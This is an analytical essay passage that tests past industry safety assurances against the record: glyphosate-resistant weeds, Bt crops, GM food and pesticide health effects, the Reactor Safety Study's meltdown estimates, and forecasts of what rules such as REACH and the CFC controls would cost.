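Glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, kills most plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant crops carry a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so a farmer can spray a whole field after the crop has come up and kill only the weeds. The obvious worry was that weeds would evolve resistance too. Monsanto addressed this worry in two short paragraphs when it asked the US Department of Agriculture to approve its first such soybean in 1993. NPR's *Why Monsanto Thought Weeds Would Never Defeat Roundup* quotes the company's view that glyphosate carried a "low risk for weed resistance". Monsanto added that several university scientists thought it "highly unlikely" that the soybean would make resistance a problem.

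Four Monsanto scientists set out the reasoning four years later in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues, 1997). They argued that few plants are naturally resistant to glyphosate, and that farmers had used it heavily for years without one verified case of a weed evolving resistance in the field. They added that glyphosate does not persist in the soil, where it would keep killing susceptible weeds and leave the resistant ones to breed. Researchers had also had little success selecting resistant crop plants in the laboratory. The scientists thought a change to the target enzyme that kept glyphosate out would probably also make the enzyme work badly, which would handicap the weed. And because Monsanto had needed such complicated genetic engineering to make tolerant crops, they thought the same changes were unlikely to arise naturally.

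That last reason seems to have mattered a lot inside the company. Former employees told NPR they had spent more than a decade and many millions of dollars on the work, and one called it Monsanto's "Manhattan Project".

Jonathan Gressel, an Israeli plant scientist, disagreed at the time in a review that Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* (1997) summarises. He pointed out that some crop species already varied in how well they tolerated glyphosate, so weeds probably did too. A herbicide that disappears quickly can still act for a whole season on a weed whose seeds all sprout at once, and many weeds had become resistant to paraquat, which disappears even faster. He also cited ryegrass in an Australian field that had survived glyphosate in 1996, after ten sprayings in 15 years. Bradshaw and colleagues list a 1996 conference paper on resistant ryegrass among their references,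 but their abstract still reports no verified case.

Gressel was right. Weed scientists knew of 20 glyphosate-resistant species by 2012, according to NPR. *Overview of glyphosate-resistant weeds worldwide* (2017) counts 38 species in 37 countries, and *Herbicide resistant weeds* (Ngo, 2020) counts 49. For comparison, the International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database (2026) listed 275 species in June 2026 with evolved resistance to at least one herbicide of any kind.

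Monsanto's prediction about the effect of its crops failed. Of the 24 resistant species known in 2014, 16 had turned up in fields of its Roundup Ready crops, according to *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014). The first cases don't count against the prediction, because they came from Australian land where nobody grew GM crops.

The Monsanto scientists had reasoned from how they themselves had made crops resistant, and they were wrong about what weeds would need to do. Powles and Preston describe populations of goosegrass and ryegrass in which a change to a single amino acid in the enzyme gives moderate resistance, enough to survive spraying. Monsanto later discovered that other weeds keep glyphosate out of the plant or store it where it does little damage. The company's clean record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because before 1996 farmers could not spray glyphosate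 over a growing crop without killing it, so they mostly used it before planting or between rows. The new crops allowed them to spray it over millions of hectares, year after year, which put far more pressure on weeds than anything in the record.

Resistant weeds cost farmers money and have led them to use other chemicals. Companies responded with crops that tolerate dicamba as well as glyphosate. *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024) describes dicamba as potentially more toxic than glyphosate and more prone to evaporate, which allows it to drift onto neighbouring fields and damage crops there.

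### Insects that survive Bt crops

Regulators expected insects to develop resistance to Bt crops and planned for it. From 1996 the EPA required farmers who planted Bt cotton to grow some ordinary cotton as a refuge for susceptible insects. The few resistant insects that survive in the Bt field then probably mate with susceptible ones from the refuge. If resistance requires two copies of a gene, one from each parent, the offspring have only one and die when they feed on the Bt crop.

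The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton, allows a rough comparison between Arizona and India. Farmers in Arizona planted refuges, and the insect remained susceptible for years. The United States later eradicated it from its cotton fields using Bt cotton and sterile moths. Most Indian farmers did not plant refuges, and by 2010 Monsanto was reporting resistant pink bollworm in Gujarat. The two places differ in many other ways, but the result is what the theory predicts.

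The longer-term record is mixed. Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière (2023) reviewed 73 cases, each covering one pest species, one country and one Bt toxin. By 2020 resistance had made the crop less effective in 26 cases, up from 3 in 2005. In 30 cases the insects were still as susceptible as before, and the other 17 showed early signs of resistance. Noack and colleagues point to resistance in corn rootworm, one of the most damaging maize pests in the United States, but also cite evidence that Bt crops can stay effective for many years if farmers rotate crops and vary the toxins. Nobody promised that insects would never adapt, and advance planning seems to have delayed resistance considerably.

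### Eating GM food

Seed companies and American regulators also said that approved GM foods were as safe to eat as ordinary ones. The most thorough check is the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), in which a committee of American scientists reviewed two decades of evidence. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier than foods from conventionally bred crops.

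The committee relied on several kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses. It examined chemical comparisons of GM and ordinary crops, experiments in which animals ate GM food, and the health records of billions of farm animals from before and after farmers switched to GM feed. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM ingredients since the 1990s, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little GM food. Cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, food allergies and autism had not risen in North America in any way that matched the spread of GM food.

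The committee could make this comparison because Europe had been cautious. Roughly half of American cropland grew GM crops by 2014, so the committee would otherwise have had few people to compare Americans with. The comparison is also crude, because national disease rates could reveal a large effect on a common illness but would easily miss a small or rare one. Many of the animal experiments used few animals and lasted only 90 days.

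Newer work has addressed part of that weakness. In 2012 a French team reported tumours in rats that had eaten a herbicide-tolerant maize for two years. The journal retracted the article, but the European Commission paid for a larger repeat. In that study, published in 2019, Steinberg and colleagues fed rats the same type of maize for up to two years and saw no adverse effects. Noack and colleagues wrote in 2024 that scientists broadly consider the direct harm from eating GM crops negligible.

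Testers have also caught a bad product. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a gene from Brazil nuts into soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Researchers at the University of Nebraska found that blood from people with nut allergies reacted to the beans, and Pioneer abandoned them before they reached the market. The episode is evidence against the idea that GM food is inherently safe, but it also gives some reason to trust the tests that other GM products have passed.

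### Why one of Monsanto's assurances held and another failed

Monsanto had the same financial interest in both assurances, and its scientists probably believed both. A company's motive is therefore a reason to check its claims, but a poor guide to whether they are true. It mattered more whether people without that motive checked them. Government and university researchers, including some who expected to find harm, tested GM food repeatedly, whereas for 40 years hardly anyone outside Kehoe's laboratory tested leaded petrol.

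Critics of leaded petrol, CFCs and glyphosate could each describe a specific way the harm would occur. Lead was a known poison, the chlorine reactions were ordinary chemistry, and weeds had already evolved resistance to other herbicides. Defenders had no good reply and pointed instead to the lack of known cases of harm. Critics of GM food had no comparable mechanism that applied to every GM crop. When they had one for a particular crop, as with the Brazil nut protein, a laboratory could test it directly.

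Exposure also grew in the cases that went wrong. CFCs accumulated, the number of cars increased, and farmers sprayed far more glyphosate, so the lack of observed harm in the early years was evidence only about lower exposure. Eating a particular GM maize, however, was much the same in 2016 as in 1998, so evidence about its safety could build up.

Studies of wildlife show the same contrast between a product and its use. Noack and colleagues judge that direct contact with GM crops poses little or no risk to the animal species tested, though they note that many studies were small, unrealistic or paid for by industry. The larger effects came from changes in farming practices. An American study they cite found that GM crops increased bird diversity overall, especially among insect-eating birds near GM cotton, while plant-eating birds declined, most of all near GM soybeans.

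### Pesticides and the health of people nearby

Bt crops have similarly brought large benefits to people's health, while herbicide-tolerant crops may have harmed it. Bt cotton needs less insecticide, which has prevented millions of poisonings a year among small farmers in India, according to a study by Kouser and Qaim that Noack and colleagues cite. Those benefits could shrink if farmers start spraying more again because of resistant insects or insects that Bt never affected.

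Herbicide-tolerant crops increased the use of glyphosate. Whether that made people better or worse off depends partly on which herbicides it replaced, because some older ones were more poisonous in the short term. In the United States, the overall toxicity of the pesticides farmers used on GM crops fell at first and later rose, partly because of resistance. Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate*, also report that some early benefits faded in American maize and soybeans as resistant weeds spread. Whether glyphosate causes cancer remains unresolved. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer at the levels people are exposed to.

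The most worrying evidence concerns newborn babies. Brazil allowed herbicide-tolerant soybeans in the early 2000s, and farmers adopted them fastest where the land suited the crop. Dias, Rocha and Soares (2023) used this uneven adoption to compare places downstream of the new soybean areas with other places. They found that more babies died, and more were born early or underweight, where the water came from areas that had begun using more glyphosate. Noack and colleagues also cite Skidmore and colleagues, who linked the increase in pesticide use in Brazil to more childhood cancer, probably through drinking water.

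Reynier and Rubin (2025) found a similar effect on births in the United States. They compared rural counties well suited to GM crops with counties that were not, before and after the seeds went on sale in 1996. Babies in the suitable counties became lighter and arrived earlier on average. The effect was about 12 times as large for the tenth of babies expected to weigh least as for the tenth expected to weigh most.

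These studies are better than simple correlations, because a county's soil and a river's direction have little to do with a mother's income or habits. But neither the Brazilian nor the American team measured glyphosate in the mothers, so something else that came with the new crops, such as another chemical in the spray, could explain the results. Common additives in glyphosate products are considerably more toxic to people than glyphosate alone. Parvez and colleagues (2018) did measure glyphosate, in the urine of 71 pregnant women in Indiana. More than nine in ten had it, and those with more of it tended to have shorter pregnancies, but 71 women are too few for the result to be conclusive.

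On this question, "no harm has been shown" was true for about 20 years mainly because hardly anyone had looked at births near the fields. Part of the older case for glyphosate's safety has also weakened. For 25 years, regulators and scientists cited a 2000 review that found no risk to human health. The journal retracted it in late 2025 because documents from lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it without being named as authors.

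## The claim that a serious reactor accident is too unlikely to matter

Defenders of nuclear power did not dispute that the contents of a reactor could kill people, but argued that they would almost never get out. Uranium fuel keeps producing heat after operators shut a reactor down, because the fragments of split atoms are still decaying, and if the cooling fails for long enough the fuel melts. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes an industry body's assurance from the late 1960s that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Regulators preferred to give a probability, but they were guessing when they put it, usually, at one in a million per reactor-year.

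### From worst cases to probabilities

In 1957 Congress was deciding how to insure the new nuclear power industry and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. WASH-740, a report by Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water, followed by the failure of every safety system, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Brookhaven did not calculate how likely this was. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and called the probability exceedingly low, but admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly.

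Reactors had grown by the time of a 1965 update, which raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second method gave odds as low as one in 10,000 trillion, which the AEC's own staff considered useless. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when a threatened lawsuit forced its release.

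By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probabilities of accidents as well as their consequences. According to Wellock, the AEC's general manager hoped the result would bury WASH-740. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had succeeded the AEC as regulator, published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

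Rasmussen's team analysed two new plants and treated them as typical of the rest. Surry 1 in Virginia is a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania is a boiling-water reactor, in which the water turns to steam around the fuel. Both are light-water reactors, meaning they use ordinary water.

For each plant, the team drew event trees. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and splits at each safety system that should respond, into one branch for success and one for failure. Some paths end in a safe shutdown and others in a melted core. To find the probability of each system failing, the team used fault trees, which start from the failed system and work backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could have caused the failure. The team took failure rates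 for the parts from the records of nuclear plants and other industries. It then multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the results for the paths that ended in a melted core.

In a made-up example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, so that path melts a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up the real paths and got about one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. It estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. It also expected reactors to keep improving, and warned that applying the figure to more than 100 reactors, or for more than about five years, would probably overstate the risk.

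The estimated frequency of a meltdown was much higher than one in a million, which surprised even Rasmussen. The predicted consequences were more reassuring. The most likely meltdown would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The worst would kill 3,300 people within about a year, nearly the same as the WASH-740 figure, but the team gave it odds of one in a billion per reactor-year. The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers and stated that an accident at any of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

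### The Lewis committee and its critics

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a fire or a shared manufacturing defect, both fail about one time in 1,000. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems. Operators kept the core covered with water by improvising.

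Rasmussen's team knew about this problem and tried to allow for it. The NRC asked a group of seven, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to judge whether the team had succeeded. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, because it contained errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had overstated the risk by giving little credit to operators who improvise, but understated it by dealing inadequately with shared causes. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the margins of error were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team had concluded.

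One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that this method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. At the time, American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a melt, which is consistent with a true rate of one melt per 1,000 reactor-years.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. Lewis said in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed the study had understated its uncertainty.

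The industry's researchers did not accept all of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* conceded that the margins of error were too narrow by a factor of 13, but argued that the estimate was probably 12 times too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, drew on a report from the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund. The article compared the estimate with the operating record of American reactors, of light-water reactors worldwide, and of both together with the US Navy's. It concluded that the true rate of core melts could be at most four times the estimate, or one in 5,000 reactor-years. Including the Navy's reactors lengthens the accident-free record considerably, but Lewis and colleagues had already questioned whether experience with them applies to power stations.

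### The forecast and the record

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, about half the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island. Whether that discredits the forecast depends on how surprising one melt was by then. If melts happen independently at a constant rate, and the forecast for a given period is m melts, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

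American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At a rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts is 500/20,000, or 0.025, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5 per cent. Counting only the largest reactors, which Lewis and colleagues put at about 300 reactor-years in 1978, would make the accident even less likely.

Far more operating experience is now available to compare with the forecast. IAEA (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency's database, listed 417 operating reactors in July 2026, with combined ages of about 13,900 years. Reactors that have closed or stand idle add more than 6,000, bringing the world total to a little over 20,000 reactor-years. For the United States, IAEA (2026) counted 94 operating reactors in January. Most are over 40 years old, and together with the closed ones they have run for roughly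 5,000 reactor-years. Light-water reactors account for perhaps 16,000 reactor-years of the world total.

| Experience | Reactor-years | Melts forecast | What happened | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to March 1979 | 500 | 0.025 | 1 | 2.5% |
| United States, to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, counting accidents | 16,000 | 0.8 | 2 | 19% |
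| All reactors, counting accidents | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| All reactors, counting melted cores | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

The last two rows include Chernobyl, a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never studied. The last row also counts the three core melts at Fukushima in 2011 as separate events, although the formula assumes independence and one earthquake and tsunami caused all three. The third row is therefore the fairest comparison for the study, and its result, with a probability of 19 per cent, does not refute the forecast.

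Estimates lower than Rasmussen's fit the accident record much less well. If the rate had been one core melt per million reactor-years, the probability of two or more accidents at light-water reactors would have been about 1 in 8,000. If Rasmussen's estimate had been 12 times too high, as Science Applications thought likely, the probability would have been about 1 in 500.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, counted five melted cores in 15,000 reactor-years, a historical rate of about one per 3,000 reactor-years. They put the plausible range at one per 1,000 to one per 10,000, which would exclude Rasmussen's estimate, but they acknowledge disputes over how to count Chernobyl and Fukushima. They also used near misses, weighting each by the probability that it would have ended in a melt. This method suggests that the annual risk of a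 melt at an American reactor fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below one in 10,000 and perhaps as low as one in 100,000.

The accident record supports part of this claim. If the rate had stayed at one core melt per 500 reactor-years, the probability of no more American melts in the next 4,500 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 8,000. Either reactors became safer, or Three Mile Island was bad luck, or both. But the record is not enough to tell whether the rate is one in 20,000 or one in 5,000, since there would be a good chance of seeing no melt at either rate. Wheatley and colleagues attribute the improvement to changes the NRC required after Three Mile Island. People did learn from error, as Wildavsky said they would, but regulators had to make companies act on the lesson, and much of today's low risk comes from the rules.

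### Operators, floods and a Soviet test

At Three Mile Island the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, though it appeared closed on the control panel. Operators believed the reactor held too much water when it was losing water through the valve, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators noticed in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned of it.

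Rasmussen's team deserves some credit for finding that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not adjusted its research or its rules to reflect this finding. The NRC and the industry had used the study's estimate of total risk to reassure people and neglected its list of weak points, which was more reliable.

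Fukushima is a clearer failure of the calculation. The earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators, which were supposed to be independent of one another. Rasmussen's team had obtained its figure for 100 reactors by multiplying the risk of one by 100, as if each would fail independently of the others. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, the same tsunami caused major flooding, but one of four outside power lines survived and the operators saved all the reactors. Analysts have not solved the problem of accident paths missing from their models. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had failed to capture 30 per cent of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

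Chernobyl is weak evidence about light-water reactors. Its reactor could surge in power when cooling water turned to steam, and it had no Western-style containment building. It exploded in April 1986 during a test for which operators had disabled safety systems. The accident is still relevant to judging official assurances. Two months earlier, Vitali Sklyarov, Ukraine's minister of power, had told the magazine *Soviet Life* that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. Reactors of that type had by then run for fewer than 100 reactor-years, so his odds implied a probability of under 1 per cent that one would have melted down by that date.

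Western officials also extended accident risk estimates to reactor designs that nobody had analysed. CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, quotes a vice-president of Canada's state reactor company telling an Ontario commission that Rasmussen's findings "should not be significantly different" for Canadian reactors, which use heavy water and have a quite different layout.

### How many people died

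The prediction that most meltdowns would kill few people has held up well for light-water reactors. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The two million people living nearby received an average dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray, and most later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the radiation.

The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, reported in 2021 that it knew of no case in which radiation had directly harmed the health of Fukushima residents. It did not expect any future increase in cancer to be large enough to detect. The WHO calculated in 2013 that lifetime cancer risks would rise somewhat for infants in the most contaminated places, but it deliberately assumed high doses. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer.

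Chernobyl was far worse. Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. Children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By 2015 about 19,000 people who were under 18 and living in the affected regions at the time of the accident had developed thyroid cancer, and UNSCEAR attributed roughly a quarter of the cases to the accident. Doctors can usually cure this cancer. Soviet officials could have prevented many of the cases by warning families promptly not to drink the milk.

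Nobody will be able to identify most of the predicted deaths from Chernobyl. A group of UN agencies including the WHO estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people. In 2006 the WHO estimated that there might be up to 5,000 more deaths among millions of people who had received lower doses. These figures assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, even when the dose is small. UNSCEAR declines to make such projections because the evidence at low doses is too uncertain.

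Rasmussen's executive summary gave delayed deaths little prominence. Its comparisons with fires and plane crashes covered only people who would die soon after an accident. According to CCNR, the worst case in the full study included 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years as well as the 3,300 early deaths. Even so, nuclear power has caused few deaths so far for an energy source of its size, and coal kills many more people in normal operation, as Petr Beckmann argued in a 1976 book.

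### Evacuation and clean-up

More people have died from leaving their homes after the Fukushima accident than from its radiation. Over 150,000 people left, some on official orders and some by choice. Dozens of hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during the first hurried evacuations or soon afterwards. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of displacement and disrupted care, though this total includes people who lost their homes in the earthquake and tsunami.

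Defenders of nuclear power can reply that fear, not the reactors, did this damage. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the years of life people gained by moving away from Fukushima did not justify the cost of relocating any of them. This risk-risk trade-off is a good argument for sheltering people indoors and letting them return sooner, but a weaker criticism of the first evacuation orders. Officials gave those orders while the reactors were still out of control, and could not know that the wind would carry most of the radioactive material out to sea. Forecasts of the damage from accidents should also account for how frightened people and cautious governments will respond.

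Forecasts of financial losses were worse. L. Manning Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation, agreed that the overall risk was very low, but had told Rasmussen in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that a draft was optimistic about some consequences. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. The final study had left damage to the plant itself out of its cost estimates, so an owner or investor who relied on them would have missed the largest cost. Chernobyl eventually displaced about 350,000 people, and Belarus estimated its losses at $235 billion over 30 years.

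In 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident to 23.4 trillion yen. About 15 trillion of that, over $100 billion, is for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil, and the rest is mostly for dismantling the reactors. Rasmussen's team had put the largest possible damage outside a plant at $14 billion, or nearly $90 billion in 2023 money, with odds of one in a billion per reactor-year. Because three reactors contributed at Fukushima, the team's figures should be compared with a third of the 15 trillion yen, which is still about $6 billion in 1974 money. The team had put the odds of even $1 billion in damage at only one in a million. Part of the difference reflects how strictly Japan chose to clean up and how generously it compensated people, which engineers could not have calculated in 1975.

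These sums are less alarming when averaged over all the electricity that reactors produce. Wheatley and colleagues assumed that a core melt costs society $100 billion and happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, which comes to $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor. At the historical rate of one in 3,000, it would be about 0.3 cents. They judge the 0.1-cent figure to be several times smaller than the comparable hidden cost of fossil fuels. But nearly all of the cost of a melt falls on one country at one time.

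The claim that an accident was too unlikely to matter was therefore correct about deaths from Western-type reactors but wrong about much else. Its defenders were too sure of their estimates of how often accidents would happen, partly because they underestimated human error and failures that share a cause. They also judged accidents mainly by how many people they would kill, and so gave too little weight to the homes, land and money lost.

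## The claim that rules will ruin an industry or drive it abroad

Rasmussen's team underestimated the financial cost of a reactor accident. Forecasts of the cost of safety rules have more often been too high, and companies' own forecasts have usually been the least accurate. Opponents of a new rule tend to predict that it will cost roughly what companies say and that firms will close or leave because of it. These predictions need separate tests, because a small extra cost can close a factory that barely makes a profit, while a large one may not close any if customers are willing to pay it.

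### What REACH cost

REACH requires a company to register every substance it makes in the European Union, or imports there, in amounts of at least a tonne a year. If safety data don't exist, the company has to pay for tests. The deadline was 2010 for the substances sold in the largest amounts, 2013 for the next group and 2018 for the rest.

While REACH, the EU's chemicals law, was still a draft, the Federation of German Industries paid the consultancy Arthur D. Little to forecast its effects. In the worst case, the firm expected Germany to lose 2.35 million jobs and more than a fifth of its production. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, initially expected the law to cost industry €20 to €30 billion, while the European Commission forecast €2.3 billion over 11 years. ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019) compares these figures with a reported cost of about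 €3 billion for registration. Cefic's forecast was 7 to 10 times that reported cost, and the Commission's was about three-quarters of it.

Official figures suggest a somewhat higher total than the one from ChemSec, a Swedish group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) puts the cost of the first two deadlines at €2.3 to €2.6 billion, against a forecast of €1.7 billion. For the 2018 deadline, the Commission had only an advance estimate of up to €1.36 billion, which assumed that companies could not use cheaper substitutes for testing. Together these come to between €3.7 and €4.0 billion, against an inflation-adjusted forecast of €2.6 billion for all three deadlines.

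*The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs* (Ackerman, 2006) gives another early forecast, the one that came closest. It is from a study that Ackerman, an economist at Tufts University, had directed for the Nordic governments.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Forecast divided by ChemSec's €3 billion | Forecast divided by €3.7–4.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cefic | €20–30 billion | 7–10 | 5–8 |
| Ackerman's Nordic study | €3.5 billion | 1.2 | 0.9 |
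| European Commission | €2.3 billion (€2.6 billion after inflation) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The actual costs are known only roughly. Consultants estimated the cost of the 2013 deadline partly from the answers of 86 companies, and the 2010 figure could be anywhere from €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. The European Commission thinks its forecast was too low mainly because companies relied less than expected on computer models that predict a substance's toxicity from its structure. The forecast also left out the work of sharing test data with competitors, which legislators later made compulsory.

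Registration is also only part of the law. Companies need permission to keep using some of the most hazardous substances, and applying costs about €120,000 for each use, but nobody has added up what they spent replacing such substances. The EU also restricts certain substances outright, and nine of those restrictions cost an estimated €170 million a year and bring benefits of more than €380 million. In one survey, nearly a third of companies said they had been affected when a substance disappeared from the market because registering it cost too much.

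These omissions matter because Cefic's forecast was for the total cost to industry. Ackerman reports that the highest ratio of indirect to direct costs in any government, academic or campaigners' study of REACH was about six to one. At that ratio, direct costs of €3 to €4 billion would bring the total to €21 to €28 billion, and Cefic would have been right. Other evidence suggests a much lower ratio. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, cite models of the whole American economy in which the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 per cent higher than what firms spend on compliance. On that basis, REACH registration would cost at most about €6 billion in total. Cefic's forecast was therefore probably at least three times too high, but nobody has measured the indirect costs.

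Nobody has attributed a specific number of lost jobs to REACH either, so we can't calculate a ratio of predicted to actual losses for the German forecast. It still looks badly wrong, because employment in Germany rose from about 40 million when the EU adopted the law to about 45 million when the last registration deadline passed. Growth could have hidden some losses, but hardly the loss of a fifth of production.

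The consultants' estimate of direct costs was only slightly higher than other people's, but according to Ackerman they then arrived at indirect costs 650 times as large. They assumed that a firm facing higher costs would produce less, and never switch to a safer substance or invent one. In their estimate, production fell on average by nine times as much as costs rose. They also spread the costs over 7 years instead of 11, which raised the annual burden by more than half. Ackerman is wrong, however, to say that they exaggerated the loss by multiplying separate effects. Multiplying cuts of 10 and 20 per cent leaves 72 per cent of output, while adding them would leave only 70 per cent.

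The law also changed after the first forecasts. According to ChemSec's *Cry Wolf*, the German consultants lowered their figure to 1.74 million lost jobs for a later draft of the law, and the forecast in a study for French industry fell from 670,000 lost jobs to 360,000. Legislators exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, and required less data on substances sold in small amounts. Cefic and the German federation were therefore partly forecasting the effects of a stricter law than the one that passed, and their forecasts may have helped to soften it.

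Small firms did fare worse than large ones. In the survey that the European Commission used, 36 per cent of small and medium-sized firms had seen substances withdrawn after the 2013 deadline, compared with 25 per cent of large firms. Some small firms gave up a line of business or closed. These findings modestly support Wildavsky's argument that having to prove safety favours large organisations.

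### Vinyl chloride and CFCs

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas that causes a rare liver cancer. In 1974, after several plastics workers had died of this cancer, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sharply lowered the limit on workers' exposure to the gas. Its consultants expected this to cost about $1 billion, and industry's estimates were higher. According to Ackerman, the actual cost was about a quarter of the consultants' figure. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a process that stripped leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic. Harrington and colleagues note that the process also improved production.

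Makers and users of CFCs objected to the cost of controls as well as to the science. In the 1980s Cefic warned of "very large" costs, bankruptcies among smaller firms, and effects on inflation and employment. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving production within ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal was to end production by 1996, yet the estimate had fallen to $2.45. Both figures were forecasts, so they show only that expectations changed. ChemSec also reports that car manufacturers said in 1993 that replacing CFCs in air conditioning would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car. By 1997 the actual figure was $40 to $400. The forecast was therefore 1.6 to 30 times the actual figure, depending on the car.

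The saving came largely from a coolant called HFC-134a, which nobody could produce commercially in 1986. By the early 1990s most new American cars with air conditioning used it. But HFC-134a is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down the whole group of chemicals it belongs to. Comparisons from the 1990s leave out the cost of that second replacement.

Some CFCs were harder to replace than people expected. James Hammitt found that cost forecasts made before the Montreal Protocol were much too high for the two main CFCs but slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent. Forecasts made soon after the agreement tended to be too low.

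### What larger samples show

People tend to remember the largest errors, so a few well-known cases say little about forecasts in general. Harrington and colleagues looked for every environmental or workplace safety rule that had both a regulator's forecast and a detailed later measurement. They found 25, mostly American, and called a forecast accurate if it came within 25 per cent of the outcome. For total cost, 12 forecasts were too high, 2 were too low and 5 were accurate, while 6 were impossible to judge. (The paper's abstract says 6 were too low, but that is the count for cost per unit of pollution removed.)

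Many of these rules cost less in total than expected because they removed less pollution than expected. Some firms did not comply, and in other cases there was less pollution to remove than regulators had thought. OSHA's 1976 limit on fumes from coke ovens, for example, cost far less than expected mainly because companies did not fully obey it. The two federal agencies in the sample, the EPA and OSHA, underestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution about as often as they overestimated it.

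European forecasts show a similar pattern. *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* (Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues, 2006) summarises six case studies that the Institute for Environmental Studies (IVM) in Amsterdam led for the European Commission. Forecast costs were often about twice the actual costs. They were 6 to 10 times too high for pollution controls on British power stations, but almost right for Belgian ceramics factories, and the evidence on packaging was inconclusive. The report also covers a Dutch plan with about 400 measures, for which the forecast of €12.4 billion was only 13 per cent too high. The Dutch had collected good statistics on environmental costs since 1979.

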